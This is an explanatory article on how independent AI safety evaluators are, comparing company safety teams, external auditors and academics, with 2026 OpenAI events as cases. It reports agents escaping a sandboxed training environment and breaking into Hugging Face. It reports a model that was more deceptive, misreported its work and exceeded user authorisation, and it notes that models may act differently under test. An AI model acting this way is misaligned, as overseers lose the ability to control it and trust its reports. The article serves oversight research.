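# Independence of AI safety evaluators: company safety teams, university researchers and external auditors

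## What does independence mean for those who judge AI safety?

An AI safety evaluator is a person or organisation that judges whether an AI system is safe enough to release or keep in use. The most capable general-purpose systems come from a handful of companies called frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Outsiders can see little of how these companies build and test their models, so an official, hospital manager or ordinary user who wants to know whether a new model is dangerous has to rely on someone else's judgement. Independence is one of the things that make that judgement trustworthy.

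Three groups make most of the judgements about AI safety. Company safety teams work for the developer, testing its models, building safeguards and advising on release. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members are AI developers, describes a typical process in which internal teams first assess a model's capabilities and then whether its safeguards are sufficient. Outsiders may confirm the findings or supply expertise that the company lacks. University researchers work for institutions that do not sell models, and mostly study AI systems through public interfaces. External evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test its models or examine its practices. Some are companies, some are non-profits, and a few, such as the UK AI Security Institute, are government bodies.

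People in all three groups give advice, which someone else can accept or reject. A safety team may urge its managers to delay a launch, for example, but the managers decide. Some also testify, which means telling a parliament, court or regulator, on the record, what they know. Certifying is rarer and carries more weight. It means that someone with the authority to do so formally states that a system or company meets a standard. Managers can question an adviser, but few people question a certificate, and a buyer, insurer or regulator can act on it without reading the reasoning behind it.

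### Evaluation, audit and certification

"Evaluation" is the loosest of the terms. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, defines it in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) as "a set of tasks presented to a model". A footnote in that guide adds that others call such a set a benchmark and use "evaluation" for the whole activity of testing. The wider sense is more useful for questions about independence. In that sense, an evaluation is any test or investigation of what a model can do or tends to do, whether or not there is a standard for the model to pass.

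An audit is narrower. The auditor uses non-public information to check a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard, then gives an explicit conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of what an AI audit would involve. It calls for auditors both to verify a company's claims and to assess its systems and practices against outside standards. The assessment is needed because a company that claimed only to have "thought about safety" before a release would easily pass a check of its claims.

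Suppose a developer announces that its chatbot refuses 99% of requests for help with nerve agents. Sending the chatbot ten thousand such requests and counting the refusals is an evaluation. An auditor would also check whether the tested model was the one customers use, whether the company had dropped its worst test runs without disclosing it, and whether managers followed their own written release policy. The auditor would then sign a conclusion. Some writers also use the term "assurance", which Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), at Carnegie Mellon University, distinguish from auditing. They want a third party to provide it to prevent conflicts of interest.

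Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a system or company has met a standard. It therefore requires a standard and an authority, while an evaluation requires neither. According to Brundage and colleagues, as of January 2026 no set of auditing criteria for frontier systems was universally accepted, and none was detailed enough. Certificates also become outdated, because developers change their models far more often than manufacturers change an aircraft. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose "live certification", in which each certificate lists the conditions it depends on (the model version, the safety settings, the route by which customers reach the model) and stops being valid when one of them changes materially. There is no agreement on how large a change must be to count as material.

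### Independence in fact and in appearance

Financial and government auditors were debating independence long before anyone tested chatbots, and their vocabulary also suits AI evaluation. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, distinguishes two kinds. Independence of mind, or independence in fact, means that an auditor can work "without being affected by influences that compromise professional judgment". Those influences can include money, career interests, loyalty and pressure. Independence in appearance means that a reasonable and informed outsider would find no good reason to suspect that such influences had affected the auditor's conclusions.

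The word "informed" is important in that definition. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) has its members apply a "reasonable and informed third party test", which excludes both unreasonable suspicion of an auditor and the trust of people who don't know who pays the auditor.

An evaluator can be independent in fact without appearing so, or appear independent without being so. A safety researcher who would resign rather than soften a finding, but whose savings are in her employer's shares, is independent in fact but not in appearance. A consultant who has no visible tie to a developer, but privately hopes to work there next year, looks independent and may not be. Both have a conflict of interest, meaning a tie that gives someone a reason to depart from the evidence, whether or not they do. GAO's *Updating Government Auditing Standards* gives the example of an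 auditor enrolled in a federal small-business loan programme, who should not audit that programme. The rule applies to honest and dishonest borrowers alike because nobody can tell them apart from outside.

*Frontier AI Auditing* calls for audits that several of its authors' employers would be natural candidates to carry out. These employers include METR and Apollo Research, which already assess frontier models. Readers should know about this connection, though it isn't evidence that the authors are wrong.

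Personal financial ties are the easiest to spot. The chapter *General Standards* in an older edition of GAO's rules names three kinds of impairment to independence: personal, external and organizational. Organizational impairment fits a company safety team best. Even if every member is scrupulous and owns no shares, the team still reports to people who want to ship the product. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues do not accept a company's internal audit department as independent, even if it operates at some distance from the product teams.

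Independence also comes in degrees, and no evaluator is completely independent. A letter to the SEC (2000), the American securities regulator, cites the Cohen Commission, a 1978 accounting inquiry that thought complete independence was impossible in practice because the client hires and pays the auditor. Whether payment changes what auditors find is an empirical question, and there is evidence on it from other industries. What the Frontier Model Forum calls "methodological independence" is a weak form of independence. An evaluator that uses its own methods is valuable because it may look where the company did not, but it can still need the company's goodwill to get its next contract.

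### Competence, access and authority

An evaluator's independence is separate from their expertise, access and authority, though people often use "independent" as general praise that seems to include knowing the subject. Suppose a developer is a week from releasing a model that may help its users break into computer networks. A retired judge has no ties to the developer, but she cannot read code, has seen only the press release and has no say in the decision. A network-security expert could find the flaw in two days if he had access to the model, but he owns shares in the company. A filing clerk at the company can open every test log, but he understands none of them and is afraid of losing his job. A minister could stop the release, but she has no technical training, has seen no logs and relied on the developer's donations for her last campaign.

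Independence alone is not enough for an evaluator to tell the public whether an AI model is safe, and neither is competence, access or authority alone.

Evaluators tend to have some of these qualities and lack others. Brundage and colleagues observe that a developer's statements may rest on excellent inside knowledge but lack credibility, while outside assessors may have no conflicts of interest but lack the access needed to judge the risk. Comparing the two requires some way to weigh knowledge against candour.

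### DeAngelo's definition of audit quality

Accounting research has had one since DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined the quality of an audit as the joint probability that the auditor discovers a breach in the client's accounting system and reports it. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, count this among the two most cited definitions in the literature. With a serious safety flaw in place of the accounting breach, it becomes

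q = d × r

where d is the chance that a checker discovers a flaw that exists, and r is the chance that the checker reports a flaw once it has discovered it. Skill and access determine d. Independence determines r. Because the two multiply, a high value of one cannot rescue a value of the other near zero.

The split is a little too clean, because a lack of independence can also lower d. People who would rather not find a problem tend to search less hard, and cohesive teams talk themselves out of doubts. Brundage and colleagues give two reasons why internal evaluation falls short, which roughly match the two variables: developers can foresee the risks of their own systems only to a limited extent, and their incentives discourage caution.

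The meaning of "report" also depends on who is told. An auditor of company accounts reports to shareholders. A safety team that finds a flaw will very probably tell its managers, but the public may never hear of it. For someone outside the company deciding whether to trust the model, r has to mean the chance that the finding reaches people outside the company.

DeAngelo had a theory of what keeps r high. As Simunic and Stein (1986) explain it in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, an auditor expects a stream of profitable fees from each existing client, which gives the client a hold over the auditor because it could leave. But an auditor who hides a breach to please one client risks losing all the others if the truth comes out, so the income from the other clients works like a bond posted against cheating. Large firms post a larger bond, and should be more independent.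 Simunic and Stein objected that the argument rests on an auditor's costs falling as it learns a client's business, which nobody had demonstrated. They also found the link between the size of the bond and the chance of *discovering* a breach very vague. That second objection seems right, and it is a reason to treat d and r separately, since fear for its reputation may make an auditor report a breach but does not give it the skill to find one. In frontier AI, there are also so few developers that an evaluator who specialises in them has few other clients to lose, which weakens the bond.

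The main rival definition, which Rajgopal and colleagues take from DeFond and Zhang (2014), describes a better audit as one that gives "greater assurance of high financial reporting quality". It is based on the state of the accounts afterwards rather than the auditor's conduct, so it includes an effect that q leaves out. A developer that expects an inspection may fix its model beforehand, leaving nothing to discover or report. Brundage and colleagues expect AI audits to have this effect. They also cite safety problems that British and American government testers found before release and that developers then fixed. DeAngelo's definition is still more useful for the narrower question of how much readers should change their views when an evaluator reports no serious flaw.

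### What a clean report is worth

Simunic and Stein treated an auditor's credibility as a matter of Bayesian revision. The user of the accounts starts with some probability that they contain a material error, and lowers it after a clean audit by an amount that depends on how good the auditor's tests are. The same calculation works for AI models. If p is the chance of a serious flaw before anyone has checked, and if false alarms never happen, the chance of a flaw after a clean report is

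p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)]

Every input below is invented. Imagine 1,000 new models, of which 100 have a serious flaw (p = 0.1). A company safety team has full access and finds 80 of the 100 (d = 0.8), but only half of its findings become public (r = 0.5). It therefore gives a clean report to 960 models, 60 of which have a serious flaw. The other rows work in the same way.

| Checker | d | r | q | Flawed models with a clean report | Chance of a flaw after a clean report |
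|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety team | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 60 of 960 | 6.3% |
| External auditor | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 55 of 955 | 5.8% |
| Academic | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.14 | about 86 of 986 | 8.7% |

The academic is the most independent of the three, but her clean report is the least informative. She can examine only the public version of the model, so her silence mostly reflects how little she could see. Making her perfectly independent would lower the last figure only from 8.7% to 8.6%, while giving her the auditor's access would lower it to 5.5% by raising d to 0.5.

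The company team, by contrast, already finds most flaws, so it would gain most from reporting more of them. Raising r from 0.5 to 0.9, with everything else unchanged, cuts the chance of a flaw after a clean report from 6.3% to 3.0%. So although clean reports from the company team and the external auditor are almost equally reliable, a government that wanted to improve them would protect company staff who speak out and give external auditors more access.

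None of the three reports changes the reader's estimate much. Lowering it from 10% to 1% would take a q of about 0.91, which means a checker who almost never misses a flaw or keeps quiet about one. If there are no false alarms, a reported flaw is certainly there, whoever reports it. False alarms do happen, and a fuller model would need a third number for them. The asymmetry between good and bad news would then be weaker but would remain, because a company team's conflict of interest makes it more believable when it announces a serious flaw in its own product.

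The same arithmetic shows why it matters whether an evaluator appears independent, as well as whether it is. DeAngelo's wording refers to the probability *as the market assesses it*, and the market can be wrong. If the external auditor has a hidden tie that lowers its true r from 0.9 to 0.5, readers who don't know about the tie will still believe that the risk after a clean report is 5.8%, when it is 7.7%. If a company team would publish nine findings in ten but outsiders assume it would publish five, its clean report justifies a risk estimate of 3.0%, but readers act on 6.3% and good evidence is wasted because they have no grounds to believe it.

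### Moving the auditor inside

If outsiders see too little, one remedy is to make them embedded evaluators, who are external evaluators working inside a developer with access to its internal systems and staff. Suppose that embedding the auditor raises d from 0.5 to 0.7, but the developer asks for something in exchange, such as a right to approve what the auditor publishes, and this cuts r from 0.9 to 0.6. Then q falls from 0.45 to 0.42. The auditor now discovers 70 of the 100 flaws instead of 50, but the public hears about 42 instead of 45. The chance of a flaw after a clean report rises from 5.8% to 6.1%.

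With these numbers, embedding benefits the outside reader only if r stays above about 0.64. Whether r exceeds that threshold in a real arrangement depends on the contract. The developer may gain either way because it learns of 20 more flaws, and if it repairs them, the world is safer even though the public is no better informed. A reader who has only the published report cannot tell whether the developer made those repairs.

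### Several checkers

Using all three imperfect checkers works well if their errors are unrelated. The company team passes 60 of the 100 flawed models. The external auditor still has its usual 45% chance of catching and reporting each of those 60, so it passes 33. A model with clean reports from both has a 3.5% chance of a serious flaw. With the academic added, all three miss about 28 flawed models, and the chance falls to 3.0%.

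All of that depends on the two evaluators' misses being unrelated. If some flaws are obvious and others subtle, the auditor might catch every flawed model the company team catches, plus five more. Together they would then let 55 flawed models through, the same number as the auditor alone, so the company team's approval would add nothing. In an intermediate case, where the auditor catches only a fifth of the flawed models the company team passed, 48 get through, and a model passed by both has a 5.1% chance of being flawed. Depending on how much their misses overlap, that chance could be anywhere from 3.5% to 5.8%, and a reader can't tell which from the two approvals alone.

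AI evaluators probably share many of the same errors. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that third-party evaluators may use public benchmarks, and that a model can score higher on a benchmark if its training data included the questions. Every evaluator who relies on that benchmark then makes the same mistake. The network also warns that models may behave differently when something in the input suggests a test. If a model does this, a company team, a government institute and a professor could all reach the same wrong conclusion, and their agreement would look like strong confirmation.

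Errors in reporting can also be correlated. Two evaluators who depend on one developer for access have the same reason to keep quiet about a given finding.

Brundage and colleagues want a large and varied pool of auditors, partly to get different methods and partly to avoid a single point of failure. They also suggest measuring how often auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. These proposals conflict somewhat, because high agreement shows that auditors apply a method consistently but would be just as high if the method missed some class of flaw. A second auditor who runs the same tests on the same copy of the model may add almost nothing. An academic with poor access but an unusual idea about where to look can still catch a flaw that everyone else has missed, even if their q alone is only 0.14.

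## How independent are company safety teams?

A developer's own safety staff are probably more likely than any other evaluators to find a flaw in its AI models. The chance that their findings reach anyone outside the company is harder to estimate, and it depends on what their employer pays them, what it lets them publish and what happened to colleagues who spoke out.

### What safety staff can see

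Company safety staff can watch most of a model's development, while customers see only the finished model. During training, a developer regularly saves copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints. Staff can compare checkpoints to see when an unwanted behavior first appeared, then search the training data for the cause. When OpenAI agreed to let in four outside assessors in November 2026, it said the resources its own researchers use include checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and conversations with the engineers who did the work (quoted by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI offered the assessors some of these resources.

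Staff can also see accidents as they happen. On 20 September 2026, OpenAI was training an agent, a model that carries out computer tasks by itself, in an environment meant to have no internet connection. The agent found a gap and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, a monitoring system alerted the company after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The public learned of it on 25 September, when OpenAI chose to report it.

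Colleagues may be the source of information that outside evaluators find hardest to replace. If an engineer mentions over lunch that her team reran a test until the model passed, a safety researcher at the table knows which log to check. An outside evaluator might never think to look at that log, even with permission to read all of them.

Staff can miss things even when they have access. After the September incident, OpenAI reviewed its records and found other cases of unauthorised internet access that nobody had noticed at the time.

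### Pay, secrecy and managers who want to ship

AI developers commonly pay staff partly in shares, and the sums can be large. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) puts the valuation in OpenAI's latest funding round at $1.25 trillion. A researcher whose shares were worth $2 million at that valuation would lose $200,000 if she published a finding that knocked 10% off the company's value. Her shares would also give her a reason to prevent a disaster that could ruin the company, but she could act on that by telling her manager privately. Going public would cost her money even if the flaw never hurt anyone. The prospect of promotion creates a similar incentive to stay quiet when the managers who decide on it also have launch dates to meet, though outsiders can rarely tell whether someone was denied a promotion for objecting.

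In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign agreements never to disparage it, and that anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised, and the company dropped the terms, but confidentiality agreements remain. A month later, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns outside their companies, as South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* describes. OpenAI replied that it had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee led by board members, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), but both lead to people inside the company.

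Without a ban on disparagement, employees can give their opinions of a company, but a confidentiality agreement can still stop them from disclosing facts. By 2026 OpenAI's staff had considerable freedom to give opinions. In September Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher there, posted that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. His colleague Tomek Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* quotes both posts. They show that staff could dissent publicly, but they don't identify flaws in particular models.

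Even mass dissent can be fairly safe for employees when their employer agrees with it. In 2026, nearly 1,400 people signed a letter asking the US government to help make it possible to slow AI development. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI endorsed the letter's aim and that its chief scientist and head of safety signed it.

Employers can also decide whether their safety teams' research papers are published. *Frontier AI Auditing*'s lead author, Miles Brundage, used to advise OpenAI on its readiness for very capable AI. When he left in 2024, he gave constraints on publishing as one of his reasons, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. In the same article, a former senior employee discusses the reassignment of Aleksander Mądry, who had led OpenAI's work on catastrophic risks, and says Mądry was at one point the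 only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all".

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes how company safety teams typically decline. Executives are keen on a team for a while, then commercial incentives take over and the company gradually cuts the team's funding. When frustrated employees speak out, the company disbands the team in a reorganisation and announces that safety is now everyone's job. The examples, from Meta, Google and OpenAI, all ended badly enough to make the news. Teams that kept their budgets and influence would get much less coverage.

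### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave a false account of what it had done. It also went beyond what users had authorised, without checking with them first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

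Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model was less likely to stop before finishing a task, a behaviour OpenAI calls "model laziness". Customers want this improvement, but Jain said the right balance was difficult to find. An agent that pushes through obstacles will also ignore some that people put there on purpose.

This is good evidence that safety findings can stop a launch. The decision came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where the company had to make do with a cheaper model. OpenAI took nearly two months to release a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra.

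OpenAI's decision to hold back the agent is weaker evidence that its safety team is independent. An agent that oversteps its instructions and then misreports its work is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, so commercial managers had their own reasons to hold it back. OpenAI was also dealing with a series of security incidents, and another accident would have been unusually damaging. A harder test of the team's independence would be a model that customers loved and only the safety team wanted to stop.

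Outsiders also see the launches that executives cancel but seldom hear about the objections they overrule, so they cannot work out how often executives side with the safety team. They cannot check how strict the standard was either. Jain told The Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the newspaper's report did not name the evaluations, as The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* points out.

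### Warnings and departures

One overruled objection became public. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Months earlier, two employees had emailed top executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees said OpenAI added no further security measures. The New York Times saw the emails, and DT Next also ran its report, under the title *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. An OpenAI spokesman told the Times that the company took such concerns seriously and needed to move faster.

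OpenAI has since given some support to the employees' case. In October it said that its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead in a replay of the Hugging Face incident. Its engineers knew by then what to look for, so the original monitors might have done less well even with more investment. Still, the two employees had found a real weakness and reported it to people who could fix it. The public learned of it only after the damage, from a newspaper. The two employees would count towards a high d and a low r.

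Other staff have resigned so they could speak out. David Robinson, a senior member of OpenAI's Safety Systems team, left in late September 2026 and criticised the company's "unimpeded optimism" in The Atlantic, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic earlier that month with a warning about the race between developers. Resigning removes the fear of dismissal, and giving up a well-paid job makes a warning more credible. But former employees lose access to the company's logs, so their knowledge soon goes out of date, and their confidentiality agreements may still bind them.

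### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October, three days after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI said it had dismissed three researchers for mishandling sensitive information. They were Balesni, Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The fullest account from both sides is a Wall Street Journal article, which also appeared in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

The background is a dispute about how models reason. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and staff can read this text, called the chain of thought, to catch a model misbehaving. A 2025 paper led by Balesni and Korbak, with Wang as a co-author, argued that developers should preserve this ability. In summer 2026, some staff at AI companies were discussing designs that would reason for longer and write less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood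 Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni circulated it inside OpenAI and helped write a similar one. He says he discussed his version with a board member and a senior executive, and shared it with Greenblatt, without company secrets, after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it.

Korbak was also in touch with Greenblatt because of METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had agreed to let METR, an outside evaluator, investigate the attack, and had put Korbak on the team that worked with METR. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. Korbak says he wrote to Greenblatt both on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

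On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model used a technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. OpenAI began looking for the leaker. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete automatically. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. A week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

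Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that it fired him over the way he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was that he had warned for months about losing the ability to monitor models. Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

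Wang's case had less to do with evaluators. She says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting, she had asked it to remove that access nearly a year before, and she had opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. All three deny ever sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being The Information's source.

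OpenAI responded on 9 October in a statement that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints in full. The company said the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what they had described. It denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns. A spokeswoman told the Journal that Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the sole reason for the firings, and that OpenAI had no problem with Wang's email access itself.

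Outsiders cannot settle the dispute from these statements, because OpenAI has not said what the further breach was. Both accounts could be partly true, since Korbak may have broken a rule about messaging apps and OpenAI may have enforced it more strictly because he was a persistent critic. To find out, someone would need to read the investigation file and the OpenAI policies in force in August, and check how the company treated other staff who used Signal.

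Developers have good reason to punish leaks. If a company could never dismiss safety staff for giving away a model's design, it would stop showing them designs, and d would fall. That justifies rules about secrets, but it does not explain why Korbak received no written reason.

OpenAI's history makes some observers less willing to trust it. In 2024, it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, over an alleged leak. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner says the company told him he would have got only a warning if he had not sent the board a memo about security.

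Whoever is right, the dismissals may make other staff more cautious. In an open letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, the three researchers wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and no longer knew which activities the company permitted. The three are not neutral, but vague rules and sudden dismissals would make most people afraid and unsure of what is allowed. The researchers asked for clear rules on working with outside safety organisations, which Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, calls "a key early test".

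One of their fears was that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, but METR was among the four assessors that signed agreements with OpenAI in November.

### Internal audit

The two employees who worried about monitoring had to take their warning to the executives who wanted to launch. Members of an internal audit team also work for the company, but they report to the board of directors instead of to the managers they check. Listed companies and banks have had such teams for decades. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, consider how one would work at a frontier developer.

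In this design, a chief audit executive identifies the greatest risks and proposes a plan of audits, which the board approves. Some audits would examine the models, for example by checking whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect how a model actually behaves. Others would examine the systems around the models, such as access controls, monitoring and incident response. A third group would examine how the company makes decisions, including who can approve a release and whether warnings reach someone with the power to act on them.

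Audits of models give the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but they are expensive, delay releases and go out of date quickly as people find new ways around the safeguards. Audits of decision-making are cheaper and stay valid for longer. They would also have suited OpenAI's problems in 2026. An auditor with an approved plan to examine monitoring would have checked it without waiting for two employees to risk annoying their bosses, and the board would have seen the result.

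Gomez and colleagues acknowledge several difficulties. Frontier developers release a major model roughly every 110 days, so about three could come out between annual audits. More frequent audits would disrupt the teams under review. Few people have the right skills, which is one reason to combine an internal head of audit with outside specialists. They also cite Jonas Schuett, who has studied internal audit at AI companies and worries that real independence is hard to keep in a fast-moving company run by its founders.

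The reporting line protects auditors only if the board also controls their pay and dismissal. If the chief executive decides both, auditors will still have reason to worry about what they write to the board. Even an internal auditor without that worry normally reports only to the board, which does not raise r. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a similar limit. Developers that sign it must assign responsibility for assessing how well they manage severe risks, and must report the results to the board or an equivalent body.

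### Whistleblower protection

On 29 October 2026, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why sharing it was grounds for dismissal (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). An employer can break a promise more easily than a law, but the law in OpenAI's home state protects only a fairly narrow set of disclosures.

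California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the report is true. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and keep anyone who uses it informed.

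Under the act, if employees show in court that their report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for a legitimate reason. OpenAI and the three researchers disagree about a similar question, and a court could demand the documents that the public cannot see.

The act protects only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer from another team who finds a problem may not qualify. It defines a catastrophic risk as, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A model that lies about its work would usually not meet that definition. The employee must also report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate.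 METR is none of these, so the act would probably not protect Korbak's messages to it, even if they were the only reason for his dismissal.

European law is wider in one respect. The EU's AI Act extends the general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the act, and the directive can protect someone who goes public after official channels have failed or when the danger is imminent. This protection still depends on a breach of the law, so an employee who thinks a legal release is reckless has much less protection.

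Agreements with evaluators can also limit the effect of employees' disclosures. Apollo Research, another of the four assessors given access by OpenAI, cannot publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest to it, Apollo is allowed to say so.

### Testing a rival's models

Developers can also ask a competitor's safety team to test their models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and both published their results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help simulated users who wanted to cause harm, while OpenAI's o3 reasoning model did well. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in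 a test of factual accuracy, so they made few false statements but were often unhelpful.

The testers had skills that few outsiders could match, and their salaries did not depend on the success of the models they were judging. But each company worked through the other's developer interface, without the training records and informal conversations available to the developer's own staff. Access was also voluntary, and either company could withdraw it. Shortly before the results came out, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude over a breach of its terms, though it said it would keep access open for safety testing.

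A competitor that tests a company's model has the opposite conflict of interest from the company's own safety team. OpenAI gains when Anthropic's Claude looks dangerous, so readers have more reason to doubt OpenAI when it reports a flaw in Claude than when it reports finding none. This holds only while the two companies are competing over safety. Because there are so few frontier developers, each can expect the rival it tests to test its own next model, and both may learn to be lenient.

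## How independent are university researchers?

A tenured professor who calls a company's AI model dangerous will keep her job, because tenure is a permanent post that a university can end only in exceptional circumstances. It exists so that academics can say unpopular things. Tenured professors can also choose what to study and publish their findings without a manager's approval. Company safety staff have neither freedom, so academics seem the obvious people to say publicly what employees can't.

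A university that pays a professor's salary rarely pays for all her experiments. She also needs grants, computing power and access to models, all of which AI companies can provide. Tenure doesn't protect her doctoral students, who often run the tests and will soon need jobs.

### Ethics boards and peer review

Universities require researchers to get an ethics board's approval before experimenting on people. One interviewee in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a policy manager at a non-profit research organisation, funds student fellowships because universities offer this oversight and are more neutral than companies. Ethics boards protect participants but do little to make the conclusions honest. The approval requirement can also put academics at a disadvantage. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that journals routinely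 waive it for company research. Companies can therefore publish experiments that independent scientists could not ethically run or repeat.

Peer review, in which other specialists read a paper before publication, is a more direct check on the paper's conclusions. Reviewers can spot a weak method, but they see only what the authors send them. If a company supplied the data and left out the unflattering part, reviewers would probably not find out.

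Reviewers also need to know who paid the authors. RAND, a research organisation, gave reviewers of *AI Security Priorities* (2026) a full statement of the authors' conflicts of interest and asked them whether the study's design or recommendations favoured anyone with a conflict. Computer scientists often disclose much less. The Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs leading conferences on language processing, did not require authors to declare conflicts at the time of *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025), which examined its papers.

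### Grants, second jobs and former students

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) searched the web pages and CVs of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. It established how the research of 149 was funded, and 77 of these (52%) had received a grant or award from at least one of 14 large technology companies. When it also counted student funding and past jobs, including internships and consulting, the share rose to 125 of 148 (84%). Among professors who had published on the ethics of AI, it was 32 of 33 (97%).

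The 97% figure excludes 16 ethics researchers whose records were unclear. If none of them had a tie, the share would be 65%. The method also biases the figure upward, because a single Google award listed on a web page was enough to count as a tie, while researchers were recorded as having no ties only if they had a reasonably complete CV. An internship 15 years ago counted as much as a current grant.

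A narrower count gives a much lower figure. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) analysed the funding acknowledged in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Companies had funded about 10% of the papers published from 2018 to 2022. The share grew from under 2% in 2015 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. These figures exclude company salaries and are minimums, since some authors don't acknowledge their funders.

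Bosten and Kleinberg looked at authors' employers instead. Of 58,687 papers on language processing published from 2000 to 2024, 27.65% had at least one author from a company, and in 2024 the share was more than a third. Only 2.68% of the 58,687 papers had company authors alone, so most papers with a company author were collaborations. The count does not distinguish a professor who wrote a paper with a Google engineer from a professor who also works for Google.

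A dual appointment creates a much stronger tie, because the professor also has a manager at the company and may need the company's approval to publish some of her papers. Abdalla and Abdalla give the example of Toronto's Vector Institute, whose faculty has included a Google vice-president and the heads of AI at Uber and Nvidia. About a third of the institute's money came from industry. If a paper lists only the author's university, readers can't tell that she has a second employer.

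Companies also give researchers credits for their cloud computing services. The University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public, for example, has received money and computing credits from Microsoft. A lab that depends on such credits may have to stop its experiments if the company doesn't renew them.

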